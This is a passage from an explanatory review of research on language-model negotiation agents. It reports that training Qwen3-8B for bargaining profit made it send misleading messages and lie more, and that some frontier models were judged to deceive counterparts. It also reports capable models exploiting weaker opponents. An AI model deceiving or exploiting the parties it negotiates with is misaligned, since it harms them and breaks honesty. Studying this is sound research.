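The comparison with theory is loose, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge, because the predictions come from different bargaining rules. When both sides know both limits and name prices simultaneously, any price between the limits can be an equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its price alone once both have named it. So even in the simplest version, theory doesn't determine how the surplus should be split. The result may also depend on the ranges, which always guarantee a worthwhile deal, and on each model playing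 against a copy of itself. The untrained Qwen3-8B, which they used for the training experiments, didn't show the effect.

The honesty scores depend on the judge. A second judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies in 10–25% of the one-sided cases for three of the models, where GPT-5.2 found 4–7%. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations by hand and matched GPT-5.2's scores only 27% of the time. When they differed, the human was usually stricter. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest, but they disagreed about the order of the others. These scores may not hold for the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

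### Training for profit makes a model less honest

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, rewarding it with its share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal. The reward had no term for honesty or deception, and training included a small penalty for departing from the original model. They trained a buyer against an untrained seller that wasn't given the buyer's limit, and a seller against an untrained buyer that wasn't given the seller's limit. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the size of each update. The table shows the change from the untrained model in the same situation.

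| Trained agent | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −45% | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −46% | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +35% | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +47% | −0.72 |

All four became better at getting a good price and less honest. The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average when they agreed. Its deal rate also fell 28 percentage points from its level before training. The GRPO seller raised its untrained buyer's trust by 0.46 points on the five-level scale.

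These results show what happens when a model trains against one weak opponent. A buyer that followed a simple rule would never pay more than its limit, so the seller would have had to learn a different strategy. The buyer in the experiment still lost, and such losses would matter if a company deployed a seller like this to negotiate with customers' software.

The untrained Qwen3-8B scored about 2.0 for honesty, meaning it withheld information without lying. The CISPO seller's score fell by 0.72, to roughly the level of the larger models in the previous table, which had no bargaining training. The two experiments used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models can also send misleading messages without being trained for profit.

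The evidence that training caused the change is good for the GRPO buyer and weaker for the CISPO buyer. When a trained GRPO buyer played, the untrained seller's honesty and credulity scores mostly stayed the same, as expected. With a CISPO buyer, the untrained seller's honesty also fell by about 0.1 in both versions where the judge scored it. Training replaced each raw reward with its rank among 16 attempts. Without this step, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by only 0.18, half as much as before, while the GRPO buyer's still fell by 0.30.

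The CISPO buyer relied on messages to get better prices. Without them, its price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus below the midpoint to 1%. The CISPO seller relied on extreme offers but needed messages to close deals. When the buyer knew both limits, removing messages cut the seller's deal rate from 63% to 2.5%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself, and the seller got the larger share of the surplus. When they used CISPO and the seller was uninformed, the average surplus that the two sides realised together fell from 90% to 83% because more negotiations failed. Honesty still fell and prices still moved in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, although training used only cheap ones. The researchers trained only one small model, with its reasoning switched off, so larger models might respond differently.

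Other studies confirm that this kind of training improves payoffs. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains the same base model on alternating offers for a single good, following eBay's rules, but according to Miceli-Barone and colleagues it scores payoffs and not honesty. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter model that earned more than twice the surplus of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both with reasoning enabled. During training, the model moved through four phases, from naive bargaining to verbal persuasion.

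### Cooperation, or a failure to use information?

Untrained language models reach agreement easily, perhaps because they are cooperating or perhaps because they are bad at using what they know. Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, where players make formal offers without conversation, shows why we can't tell which from the outcome alone. The researchers ran the game with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, from the same starting positions as the human groups.

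With three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the largest possible gain, close to people's 59% but less than the Bayesian agents captured. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave the other players a large part of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them, while people rejected each other's offers more often.

Suppose a player values a blue chip at $0.90 and wants to buy two from another player, whose value for a blue chip could be anything from $0.10 to $1.00. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and the other player accepts any trade that benefits them.

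| Price for two blue chips | Chance of acceptance | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 green | 17% | $0.22 | $0.03 |
| 2 green | 44% | $0.36 | $0.18 |
| 3 green | 72% | $0.22 | $0.47 |

A price of two green chips is best for the buyer, while a price of three produces the largest total surplus. An agent might offer three because it cares about the total or because it hasn't worked out that two would earn it more. The total surplus is the same for either reason.

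The price-bargaining results favour the second explanation for the models in that study. The informed agents sent misleading messages and then made soft offers, a combination that helps neither side much. If they had wanted to help the other side, they would have had no reason to mislead it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a worthwhile deal exists may have made the agents settle early. They also cite Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), who found that language models understood their opponents accurately but failed to use that understanding to win concessions.

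A direct test is to give an agent the information it lacks and see whether it earns more. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a price-bargaining benchmark. The opponent is a program with a hidden limit, urgency and attitude. It follows a known rule, so the researchers can compute the best possible play. An agent plays once with the usual information, once with the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden traits, and once with the traits themselves. If it captures 40%, 45% and 50% of the surplus, and the best possible play captures 80%, then poor inference accounts for 5 points of the shortfall, unavoidable uncertainty for another 5, and failure to act on known facts for the remaining 30.

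Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language-model agents in this way. The leading agents reached nearly every possible deal but differed widely in how much surplus they captured, how well they used verbal cues and how accurate their beliefs were, so a high deal rate is weak evidence of negotiating skill.

Price bargaining can hide poor use of information, because every worthwhile deal captures the whole surplus and the price only divides it. With several items, players can agree and still miss some of the surplus. In the running instance, two agreeable players might settle on the equal split, worth a total of 10, and never discover the hats deal, worth 14. To cooperate well, each has to learn what the other values and act on it. This is why the logrolling in Jiang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of skill than a high deal rate.

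The same skill can also help one side at the other's expense. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in three types of negotiation, including dividing items. More capable models raised the total payoff but also took more from weaker opponents. The switch from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of the leading models tested. More reasoning time didn't reliably improve a model's bargaining, and using a more capable model for one side didn't guarantee that both sides would be better off.
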